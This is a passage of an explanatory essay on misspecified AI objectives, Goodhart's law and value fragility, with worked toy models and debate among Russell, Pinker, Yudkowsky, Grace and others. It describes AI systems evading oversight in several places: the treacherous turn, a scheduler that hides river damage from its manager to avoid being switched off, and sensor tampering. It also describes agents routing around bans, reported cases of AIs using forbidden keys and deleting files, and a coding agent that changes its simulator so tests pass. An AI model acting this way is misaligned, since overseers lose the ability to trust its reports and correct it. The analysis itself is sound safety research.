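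In the recommendation example, the worst Pareto optimum has one attribute at 10 and the other three at zero, for a utility of 10. An agent that counts all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others ends close to this point, with revenue near 10, the rest near 0.1 and utility at 10.3. That is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out two attributes. Including every attribute still offers some protection, because an agent that values them all will always end at a Pareto optimum. Utility here could never fall to zero, since that would require all four attributes to be at their floors.

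These results show that such a proxy can exist. Cross and colleagues point out that finding out how often training would produce one would require a probability distribution over proxies, which they do not have. In another of their models, a proxy can closely match people's values on all but a tiny share of states and still give the worst state its highest score. They build this proxy by adding a thin spike at that state, and concede that the result is not particularly natural.

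An agent may also give some weight, but too little, to the attributes its designers did not measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's model, a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives an attribute outside the evaluation only 1 − λ times its proper weight. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into such an attribute than would be best for the designers, and that under fairly general conditions it puts in less.

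If quality grows with the square root of effort, their fixed budget of effort becomes the sum-of-squares constraint from the recommendation example. One can then calculate what a partial weight does:

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Their final level | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 each | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 each | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 each | 15.5 |
| 0 | 0 each | 14.1 |

If diversity and well-being get half their proper weight, people lose only 5 per cent of the best attainable utility. Both stay above zero as long as they have any weight, because under a square root the first bit of effort on an attribute is extremely productive. Where that first effort is less productive, the agent may abandon an attribute that has some weight.

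Wang and Huang describe the distortion as inevitable, but they measure it against the best possible allocation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask whether people end up worse off than they began, which is an easier test to pass. On the platform that started with a utility of 16, an agent that gave the omitted attributes half their proper weight would leave people better off than they began.

### The same curve without a shared constraint

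Utility can also rise and then fall when nothing competes for limited resources. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. They treat an option's true value G and measurement error ξ as random variables, with measured value M = G + ξ. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest M, and optimising harder means keeping a smaller fraction of them. The effect on G depends on how common very large errors are.

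When the error is independent of the true value G, the effect of stricter selection depends on how both are distributed. If both follow normal distributions, the average G of the selected options keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If G lies between 0 and 1 and large errors are somewhat more common (an exponential distribution), the average rises and then levels off. If very large errors are much more common (a power law), the average rises and then drops sharply, because the highest-scoring options are then the ones with extreme errors. These options are no better than ones picked at random, so the average G returns to its level without selection.

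In that case, strong selection loses the earlier gains but leaves people no worse off than random choice would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a worse result by letting the error depend on the true value. If the largest errors are most common among the worst options, the average G can fall without limit.

They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually change what the user likes. The measure used to choose among versions of the algorithm accounts for this change but has one number wrong, so it underestimates how quickly tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions, the correlation between measured and true performance was 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, while the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986.

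Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, generally drop the assumption of independence and find opposite outcomes in different cases. In the case they call benign, G and ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ. The average G then keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, even though M becomes useless for telling the remaining options apart. In another of their examples, very large errors are common and tend to go with low true values, and the average G falls to its minimum. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real target, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. The benign case supports this.

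Majka and El-Mhamdi consider Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model better suited to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to act on the state of the world, than to optimisation in general. The model also explains the fall in true performance differently from the statistical models. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent takes resources away from things people value. In the statistical models, it selects options that the measure overrates, which can happen without any change in an omitted variable. If true performance rises and then falls in an experiment, we can't tell from the shape of the curve which of these happened.

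## What greater capability adds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe an agent whose score approaches the highest that the constraint allows. A real system stops short of that score, but a more capable one usually gets closer because it picks the best-scoring option more reliably and has more options to pick from. More reliable picking moves an omitted variable further in whichever direction the objective already favours, while having more options can move it either way.

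### A factory on a river

Suppose a factory's scheduling program has one objective, to maximize the number of parts the factory makes per day. The factory cools its machines with river water and returns the water warmer, but the objective doesn't include the river's temperature. Suppose also that the harm to people from each extra degree of heating equals the benefit to them from five extra parts a day. The last column of the table uses this rate to compare each plan with the existing schedule.

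| Plan | Parts per day | Heating of the river | Net value to people, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing schedule | 100 | +1°C | 0 |
| Same machines, better order of jobs | 112 | +1°C | +12 |
| Machines at full power, with more cooling water | 121 | +9°C | −19 |

A weak planner finds only the first two plans and chooses the second, which makes people better off. A stronger planner with the same objective and the same rule for choosing also finds the third plan and chooses it, which leaves people worse off than if the factory had never installed the program.

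The article *Context disaster* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, expresses this pattern in symbols. Let U be the agent's objective and let V measure what people value, with V = 0 if nobody runs the agent. The agent first chooses from a narrow set of policies, Π₁, and later from a wider set, Π₂. The problem arises when the policy with the highest U in Π₁ has V above zero and the policy with the highest U in Π₂ has V below zero. If Π₂ contains every policy in Π₁, the best attainable U cannot fall, but the V of the chosen policy can.

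The planner can also do more damage without finding any new plans, because better estimates make it choose the more harmful plan more often. Suppose it has already found the second and third plans but has to estimate their output, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 parts. It then picks the third plan about 62 per cent of the time, and the river heats by 6.0°C on average. If better modelling cuts the standard deviation to 5 parts, it picks the third plan 90 per cent of the time and the average rises to 8.2°C. At 2 parts, it nearly always picks the third plan.

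Greater capability can also help the river. Suppose a still stronger planner discovers a cleaner process that makes 140 parts a day and heats the river by 0°C. It will switch, and people will gain 45 parts' worth of value. But it switches because 140 is more than 121, so it would have rejected the clean process if that process had made only 118 parts, even though people would have valued it at +23.

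The river stays cool only if using its water can't raise output any further. Suppose cooling the clean process's motors with river water makes it run faster, so that it produces 150 parts a day but heats the river by 12°C. A planner that finds this version will choose it, and the net value to people will drop to −5. Once a planner has made every gain in output that doesn't heat the river, any further gain must heat it, as at any Pareto optimum.

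New inventions can supply more of these free gains, and people may do well as long as the inventions keep coming. But the planner can also consider adding some use of the river to any clean plan, and the combined plan scores higher if that use yields even one extra part a day. The pressure on the river ends for good only if the best process gains nothing from river water or if output reaches a ceiling, as at the depot with 200 parcels.

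### Options nobody listed

A manager who saw the full list of plans would notice the third one and forbid it, but nobody has the full list of plans that a capable agent might consider. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* argues that in a rich domain, one where more computing power keeps turning up better solutions, an advanced agent will consider possibilities that people did not think of. Human psychology and most engineering are rich in this sense, but tic-tac-toe is not, because anyone can check every possible game.

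Some of the new options come from combining fields. The article's example is that a bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. An agent that knew about both could. It could also reason backwards from its goal through causes that belong to different subjects. In the factory, making more parts requires cooler machines, cooling them requires more water, and the water supply depends on when a dam upstream opens its gates. A scheduler that only sets machine times can't affect the dam, but one that can also write emails might persuade the dam's operator to release water at night. In Russell's notation, *n* has increased while *k* is still 1.

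Designers may also miss options they could in principle have found. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests several reasons. People look for solutions they would like, so someone with a stuck jar does not think of dynamite. They also look for solutions that resemble ordinary ones. And they stop looking too early. Once they see that a plan would raise the objective, they conclude that the agent will carry it out, without asking whether another plan would raise it more.

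In a 2009 talk, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses, which he expected to motivate art and science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that the AI would gain more compression by building devices that encrypt a long run of identical digits and then reveal the key. The encrypted digits look random, so the AI cannot compress them until it has the key. It can then compress them to almost nothing, and it can repeat this any number of times.

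The article offers these reasons as speculation and raises a difficulty for the first one. Chess players regularly search for moves they would hate their opponent to make, so people can look for options they dislike. The article suggests that this takes deliberate effort, which someone with warm feelings about an AI may not make. That seems plausible, but a few proposals picked by a critic cannot show how often designers overlook such options.

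### New uses for old things

The colour of the car's cabin had no link to travel time, so the car had no reason to change it. The lack of a link can be due to the agent's limited abilities as much as to the laws of physics. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that the value of a resource depends on what one can do with it, and therefore on the available technology. He argues that with mature technology, an agent could use basic resources such as space, matter and energy for almost any goal.

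Suppose there is a meadow behind the factory. The meadow makes no difference to a scheduler that only sets machine times, but one that can order equipment and hire builders could use it as the site for a cooling pond or another production line. The derivative ∂g/∂y for the meadow was zero for the first scheduler and is nonzero for the second, although the objective is the same.

Technology also reduces the effort needed to use a resource. If the pond would add two parts a day but building and running it would take effort that could otherwise make five, the scheduler leaves the meadow alone. When better equipment reduces that effort to the equivalent of one part, the scheduler builds the pond. Bostrom makes the same argument about expansion into space. Once an agent can build self-replicating space probes, he writes, expansion may be worthwhile even if the extra resources add very little,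 because each further acquisition takes so little effort.

He also describes exceptions. An agent that can't easily acquire resources or convert them into something useful may gain too little to justify the effort, and an agent with equally powerful competitors may find that they have already taken everything. The factory may face a similar obstacle if a farmer owns the meadow and refuses to sell. How much an agent can acquire therefore depends on its capability relative to that of the people and institutions that control the resources.

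### Outside ordinary conditions

People give each other incomplete instructions all the time, usually without harm. Stuart Armstrong argues that this is because, in ordinary conditions, the omitted variables either change along with the stated ones or hardly change at all. A beating heart normally goes with being alive and well, so someone who asks only for the first usually gets the second. A self-driving car's training data might contain thousands of trips to the airport, with no variation in whether passengers survived because none died. Both patterns become more likely to break down as an agent optimises harder and moves further from the typical environment.

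Suppose ten years of factory records show that output was higher in months when fewer workers were ill. Parts per day then looks like a reasonable proxy for the workers' health, and an ordinary manager would try to raise output partly by keeping people well. But a scheduler that can fill any vacancy within an hour may get more parts by exhausting workers and replacing them, so that high output goes with bad health.

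The river's temperature never moved more than a degree from normal in those ten years, because no manager had a way to heat it further. Neither a person studying the records nor a program learning its objective from them could work out how much people would mind a rise of nine degrees.

This weakens a common argument for relying on tests. *Context disaster* discusses what the philosopher John Danaher called the safety test objection, which holds that engineers can test an AI in a constrained environment before they release it. The article compares this to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another, which gives a statistical guarantee only if the two barrels have the same contents. Testers who saw the weak scheduler choose 112 parts and one degree of heating would learn nothing about the plan with 121 parts.

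The article also raises a second worry, that an agent that understands its testers might behave as they wish until they can no longer stop it. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. It requires an agent with long-term plans and a good model of people, whereas the first worry, that an agent will push omitted variables to extreme values, requires only that the agent have more options to choose from.

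Pinker has raised a difficulty for the view that an agent will jump far outside ordinary conditions. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), he argued that a system cannot know everything about the physical world without doing experiments, and that the physical world limits how fast these can run. People's reactions are also chaotic and hard to predict. An agent's forecasts, including those of its own score, should therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

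This would probably slow the scheduler down. It might try two degrees of heating, then three, and check the output each time. It would still have no reason to stop where people would want it to. But if the river warms in steps, people have a chance to notice and intervene, so an agent that has to experiment is less dangerous than one that can go straight to its best plan. Russell said in the same conversation that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because there would probably be early warnings.

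### The smallest possible smile

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that these effects push capable agents towards solutions that look bizarre to the people who set the goal. He uses the term for the problem that the highest-scoring version of a goal tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possible solutions. His main example is the researcher Bill Hibbard's suggestion to give AIs the goal of making people smile. Hibbard meant the AI to recognise smiles from pictures of smiling people, and to produce them by making people happy. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

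The size of each smiling face is an omitted variable here, but it determines how many faces the agent can make from a fixed supply of material. A face of width d uses an amount of material proportional to d³, so the number of faces is proportional to 1/d³. If the faces are one-tenth as wide, the agent can make a thousand times as many. Reducing the width always increases the number, so the agent makes the faces as small as it can.

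A vague instruction would explain only part of this. An agent that picked at random among everything that counts as a smile would sometimes do what its designers had in mind. Maximising the number of smiles systematically leads the agent to the smallest ones, and Yudkowsky cites Russell's observation as the reason.

The same goal looks harmless in a weak agent. *Context disaster* describes an AI that grows more capable in stages, with nothing going wrong in how it makes decisions. At first it can make people smile only by doing its job well. Later it controls some simple robots and learns that tickling works too. After the programmers rule that out, it reads enough to realise that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. With advanced technology, it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular computers that satisfy its definition of happiness using the fewest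 resources.

Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis with two premises. The first is that intelligence alone does not lead an agent to the outcome its designers meant. The second is that human values are too complex to write down in full. If designers could write them down, the best-scoring outcome would be the one people wanted. The smiley faces also depend on how the objective scores things unlike the examples it was learned from. A recogniser trained on photographs might give a molecular pattern no score. The best-scoring outcome would then be something else, perhaps printed photographs of smiles, which would not make anyone happy either.

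The example also assumes that more smiles are always better. An agent that accepts any good-enough result, known as a satisficer, has less reason to take such extreme measures.

### Banning one extreme at a time

Forbidding the factory's third plan might not be enough. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the agent's best plan is X, and the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything bad about X. The agent's new best plan may then be X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger P.

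Suppose the factory forbids any plan that raises the temperature at the river sensor by more than two degrees. The banned plan scored well because it carried heat away from the machines, and any other plan that does this will score almost as well. The scheduler could discharge the hot water below the sensor or pump it into the meadow. Output might fall only from 121 parts a day to 120, and the heat would still end up somewhere that people care about. Yudkowsky gives a more elaborate example, in which an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the building. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it stays under the limit by building other agents that flood the building for it.

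According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, three conditions make the pattern likely:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, so whatever made X attractive also makes similar actions attractive.
- The domain is rich, so the designers cannot be sure they have described everything similar to X.
- The designers have no exact test of what counts as a good result in that domain.

If a designer forbids a tic-tac-toe program to play in the centre, no other square serves the same purpose, and anyone can confirm this by checking them all. Chess is too complicated to check this way, but its rules define winning exactly, so a programmer can aim the program at winning instead of listing every bad move. A factory is also too complicated to check, and no rules define exactly what counts as success. The article notes a similar problem in human institutions, where companies that care only about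 the letter of the law often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to one that barely complies. However, it calls people who obey laws a poor analogy for algorithms.

A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the same problem, describes Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. The commenter says that after rule changes blocked some of its strategies, Eurisko several times found others close to them. This is second-hand evidence from a game in which the program had a precise goal and nothing real was at stake.

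Another commenter on the post objects that real patches are less naive than the ones in these stories, because people who maintain a system know it well enough to write a fairly general rule or fix the underlying model. For example, a limit on the total heat the factory releases would cover the river, the meadow and the air. General rules like this can block many harmful plans at once, but only if someone has identified what those plans have in common.

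Patching succeeds once the highest-scoring plan left is harmless, so the number of bans needed depends on how good the harmless plans are. If the best harmless plan makes 112 parts, the factory has to forbid every harmful plan that makes more than 112, but if it makes 140, the factory only has to forbid those that make more than 140. A more capable planner finds more plans of both kinds, so greater capability makes patching harder only if the new harmful plans outscore the best harmless plan.

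### Pinker's objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argues that stories of this kind are self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains yet foolish enough to cause disaster through elementary misunderstandings. In his view, intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker means in context. In the conversation with Russell, he said that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent", and pointed out that even a car is designed with more than one goal. Its makers want it to travel quickly, but they also install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

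Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because any set of goals that can guide a decision amounts to a single ranking of possible futures. A designer could include a thousand terms and still leave out a million that never occurred to anyone. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among their goals, he said, but many people would be upset if something changed it. An agent that is good at balancing goals can still balance only the goals it has. If the factory's scheduler also had to reduce electricity bills and late deliveries, releasing hot water into the river might help with all three goals, and a more skilful scheduler would make fuller use of it.

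Pinker's car shows that designers add terms to their objectives, and that each added term protects something. But car makers sold cars for decades before they fitted catalytic converters. Russell gave a more recent example from an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had said that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun answered, by Russell's account, that Facebook had stopped doing that years earlier because it was the wrong objective. So a competent company made this mistake, then noticed and changed course, as Pinker expects engineers to do. Such corrections work as long as the damage is reversible and the company can still change the system.

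The other half of Pinker's objection, about understanding what people mean, conflicts with his own point, made in both the Edge.org exchange and the essay, that intelligence does not supply goals. Bostrom makes much the same point in his orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On that definition, what an agent does with its knowledge of someone's intentions depends on the agent's goal. A chess player, for example, may understand exactly what her opponent is trying to do and use that knowledge to prevent it.

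A scheduler with a good model of its manager could predict that he would hate the river being nine degrees warmer. The prediction would change its plan only if his reaction affected output, for instance because he would switch the program off. The scheduler would then have a reason either to leave the river alone or to keep him from finding out.

Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean a system that always behaves as people would wish, which leaves open how to build one. Pinker's objection therefore fails to show that a capable optimiser cannot have a bad objective. But the orthogonality thesis is only that such combinations are possible. Bostrom does not claim that they are equally easy to build, and Pinker could still be right about the systems that companies will make. If training gives a system the objective of doing what its instructions mean, any improvement in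 its understanding also improves what it aims at, and greater capability would reduce the number of omitted variables.

Language models have made this possibility much harder to dismiss. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asks whether researchers at MIRI should now think value alignment is easier than they had expected, given that OpenAI's GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. He stresses that he is not accusing them of predicting that AIs would fail to understand human values. His evidence is the model's behavior, so the distinction between understanding an intention and acting on it does not explain that evidence away.

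A system that behaves well on familiar requests can still choose badly among unfamiliar options, as with the scheduler that passed its test. Some recent behaviour also fits Pinker's account poorly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes use access keys they should not use, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed at difficult tasks. Its author has seen this only occasionally and relies mainly on reports from others, especially Anthropic's documentation, and some of these cases may be misunderstandings. The author tentatively suggests that the systems are trying to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. If so, a better grasp of what the user meant would not by itself correct the behaviour.

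## Why the extreme outcome may be bad, and what it would take to rule it out

Theorems about optimisers predict extremes. Whether those extremes are bad for people depends on what people value and how much of it they can lose before the rest stops being worth having, so the theorems cannot settle the question.

### One missing value

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for expecting disaster in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that any future not shaped by goals that inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". To support this, he imagines minds that lack only one human value. A mind that never got bored of repetition would replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not whether they matched anything real, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A mind that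 valued everything except conscious experience would make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible.

The missing values are omitted variables in Russell's sense. In the first example, variety trades off against the mind's score, because once the mind has found its best experience, every minute it spends on anything else lowers that score. It therefore removes all variety from the future, just as the cheapest diet contained only one grain.

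Yudkowsky argues that trying new things is useful to an intelligent agent only up to a point. Most agents would explore for as long as exploring improved their expected results, then use the best option they had found over and over. He considers the human taste for novelty for its own sake a peculiar product of evolution. An agent without that taste would keep only as much variety as its objective required.

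Yudkowsky claims in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of several things would eliminate most of the future's expected value. Sympathy, boredom and consciousness are at the top of his list. He does not claim that every omission would do this much damage.

Mathematically, this is roughly the claim that human value behaves more like a product than a sum. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation platform example, utility was the sum of four attributes, so an agent that ignored diversity and well-being still reached 14.1 out of a possible 20. If utility were the product of the four attributes, the maximum would be 625 and the same agent would end at zero.

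### Leaving a value out and getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds this a strange use of the word "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples show that value does not survive having one component set to zero. They are little evidence about smaller errors, which she thinks are the relevant kind for a system that learns values from a lot of data. She argues that human faces would be equally fragile in this sense, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face, yet programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as someone listing human values from memory might forget boredom.

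As an added illustration of how much the distinction can matter, suppose people's utility is the product of the platform's four attributes, under the same limit on the sum of their squares. The agent maximises the same product, except that it raises diversity and well-being to a power *w*. Its objective equals people's utility when *w* is 1 and leaves out both attributes when *w* is 0.

| Power *w* | Diversity and well-being | Share of best attainable utility |
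|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 each | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 each | 89% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 each | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.7 each | 4% |
| 0 | 0 each | 0% |

Omitting the two attributes destroys all the value, but halving their importance reduces it by only 11 per cent. So Yudkowsky can be right about omissions while Grace is right about small errors. If training gave every human value roughly its proper weight, people would have much less to fear from the variables left out of the objective.

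Grace has two further reasons to think that learned values might be good enough. First, human values cover a range, because people differ and one person might reach different values after reflecting in different circumstances. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by other people. Second, a wider range includes the values of agents that behave acceptably because it is in their interest, as most ill-intentioned people do most of the time. An argument for doom has to show that AI values will fall outside both ranges, and Grace points out that nobody knows how close to human values they need to be.

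She also expects the distance to be small. Finite data leaves some error, but more data reduces it. The exception she allows is a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real values could be almost anything. Setting that case aside, she says she cannot describe a concrete, slight difference from human values that would be a disaster. (Grace also doubts that AI systems will pursue goals single-mindedly enough for any of this to matter, but these objections grant that they do.)

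### Where the errors are

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small differences between an agent's scores and the true values are harmless. Suppose the agent's score for every possible outcome is within ε of its true value. The agent picks the outcome with the highest score, so its choice scores at least as high as the truly best outcome. Each score is off by at most ε, so the true value of the agent's choice is at most 2ε below the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, errors of up to 0.01 lower the true value of the result by at most 0.02, however hard the agent optimises.

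They expect a different kind of error, in which a learned objective may be nearly right in situations people can easily judge and badly wrong in others. Their main example is an AI that tampers with all the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it is not. If people rate outcomes by what the sensors report, training teaches the system to give this outcome a high score. More data of the same kind would not help, because the ratings never distinguished a good situation from one that looks good. Human disagreement is not very reassuring either, since presumably everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

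*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a summary of the work by Cross and colleagues, contains a small example of such an error. An agent controls two railway switches, which allow four settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. The agent has the first three values exactly right but scores the collision at 1, so it chooses the crash. If its error had been at most 0.05 for every setting, it would have chosen the best one.

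A limit on the error in every state would therefore rule out the worst proxies. Cross and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee such a limit in practice, because a change confined to a few states can violate it, and a test that samples states will probably miss those few. They also lack a probability distribution over proxies. Treating simpler objectives as more likely would supply one, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe the objectives, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

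Jenner and Treutlein respond similarly to the comparison with faces. A program that generates realistic faces samples from a distribution it has learned. If one instead searches for the image that a face-recognition network rates most highly as a face, the result does not look like a face. People want advanced AI to do things that no human has done, so there are no examples to sample from, and searching for a high score is the obvious alternative. Grace's analogy fits a system that reproduces what it has learned, but fits less well if the system searches for whatever scores highest on what it has learned.

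It is unclear how much search it takes to turn a small difference into a disaster. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, the idea that a proxy which tracks true value among a limited set of options can stop tracking it among a much larger one. If the correlation vanishes, the agent's choice is on average no better than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing to people. But he notes that someone still needs to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

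Carlsmith also points out that the argument, stated this generally, applies to differences between people. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a simulation of it. If value is as fragile as the argument suggests, a future optimised for their values would be worthless to Yudkowsky, and perhaps one optimised for his would be worthless to them. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better than that by each other's standards. If he is right, either the argument has a gap or something about human minds prevents their values from diverging that far, and the argument's supporters have not yet said which.

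Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, adds that the standard example of a misaligned AI, one whose only goal is to make paperclips, makes fragility look more plausible than it should, because that goal is far more than slightly different from human values. He suggests considering instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less obvious how hard such a system would have to optimise before its behaviour became terrible.

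### Two ways of knowing nothing

Grace's question about how close is close enough needs a quantitative answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy derived one in terms of how many bits of information about people's preferences an objective must contain before it is safe to give to a highly capable agent.

In their model, a designer has a true reward function r*, which gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. An outcome is a complete record of what happens. They call this kind of objective consequentialist because the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The model doesn't cover objectives that judge the actions themselves, for example by comparing them with what a human would do. Objectives based on outcomes are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing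 cancer without knowing how to cure it.

The designer cannot write down r* exactly, so they give the agent a proxy, r̂. The agent learns how its environment works only after receiving r̂, but it learns this perfectly. It then chooses the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected score on r̂.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that know nothing about what people want:

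- The first follows an *uninformed policy*, one that contains no information about either the environment or people's preferences. The best expected true reward from such a policy is V₀, which they call the contemporary value.
- The second has an *uninformed reward function*, meaning an objective unrelated to people's preferences or the environment, but it knows the environment and optimises this objective fully. The best expected true reward from this approach is V̄, the primordial value.

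They illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If a neural network with random settings controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there. If a superintelligent robot maximises a score that a random network assigns to camera images, it rearranges the world into whatever produces the highest-scoring image, and people are unlikely to survive that. The two robots are equally ignorant of human values, but the second is competent enough to cause a disaster.

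In their definition, performance is catastrophic when the expected true reward falls below a safety threshold, V†, which lies between the two baselines. This is broader than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because if V† equals V₀, an agent that does slightly worse than the robot on the floor counts as catastrophic. An agent could also do much worse than V̄ if it deliberately minimised r*.

One practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce the number of cuts, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The objective omits the grid's safety margin, which the agent reduces until there is a serious risk of a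 catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random could hardly do this, since it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

### A plan for every contingency

The minimum amount of information is large because the designer has to write the objective before knowing which outcomes the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a toy world of numbered outcomes. Each outcome is safe with probability p_safe and attainable with probability p_att, and all of these events are independent. Safe outcomes have a true reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Every policy leads to exactly one attainable outcome, and policies are safe more often than outcomes are, so acting at random beats optimising a random objective.

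Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. These numbers are not in the original, but the steps are:

1. Sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups. One group, also picked at random, turns out to contain all the attainable outcomes. This gives each outcome the right chance of being attainable.
2. The agent goes to the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. The proxy therefore amounts to a list of 1,000 recommendations, one for each group, and the agent will use only one of them.
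3. Without any information about people's preferences, each recommendation is safe 1 per cent of the time. Raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes in that group.
4. The groups are independent, so information about one is useless for the others. The designer needs at least 1,000 times 2.33 bits, or about 2,330 bits.

Guaranteeing a safe recommendation would take log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The figure for 50 per cent is less than half of this because the designer does not have to control which recommendations are bad.

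Theorem 1 extends this reasoning to rewards between −1 and 1 and to policies with uncertain results. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. A designer who conveys the proxy in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. On the right, p_att is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might be real.

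The last term is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. For coins with probabilities *p* and *q*, it equals *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). The standard deviation σ̄ of the reward from the uninformed objective appears because the proof replaces negative rewards with zero, since probabilities can't be negative. The average after that replacement is at most V̄ + σ̄/2.

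Beyond the model's own assumptions, the theorem assumes that people's preferences are independent of what the agent can attain, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. It also gives only the minimum information a proxy needs to be safe, so a proxy could contain far more than this and still be unsafe.

### Putting numbers into the bound

Marklund and colleagues do not calculate the bound for particular values, so the following figures are worked for this text. Take a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term, V̄ + σ̄/2, of 0.01. The KL factor is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), which is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by the attainability gives the minimum:

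| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits, or about 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes |

The second row contains about as much information as a short novel. If the designer conveyed preferences only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would supply at most one bit, so the designer would have to make at least 2.3 million choices. That would be a lot of work, but possible. The last row would require at least 2.3 trillion choices, or nearly 300 for every person alive.

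The size of the bound therefore depends mostly on attainability. Making the baseline term 10,000 times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.000001, raises the KL factor only from 2.33 to about 9 bits, while making attainability 10,000 times smaller multiplies the whole bound by 10,000. Yet nobody has measured attainability for a real system. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues guess that a contingency plan might have to list "perhaps millions or billions" of outcomes.

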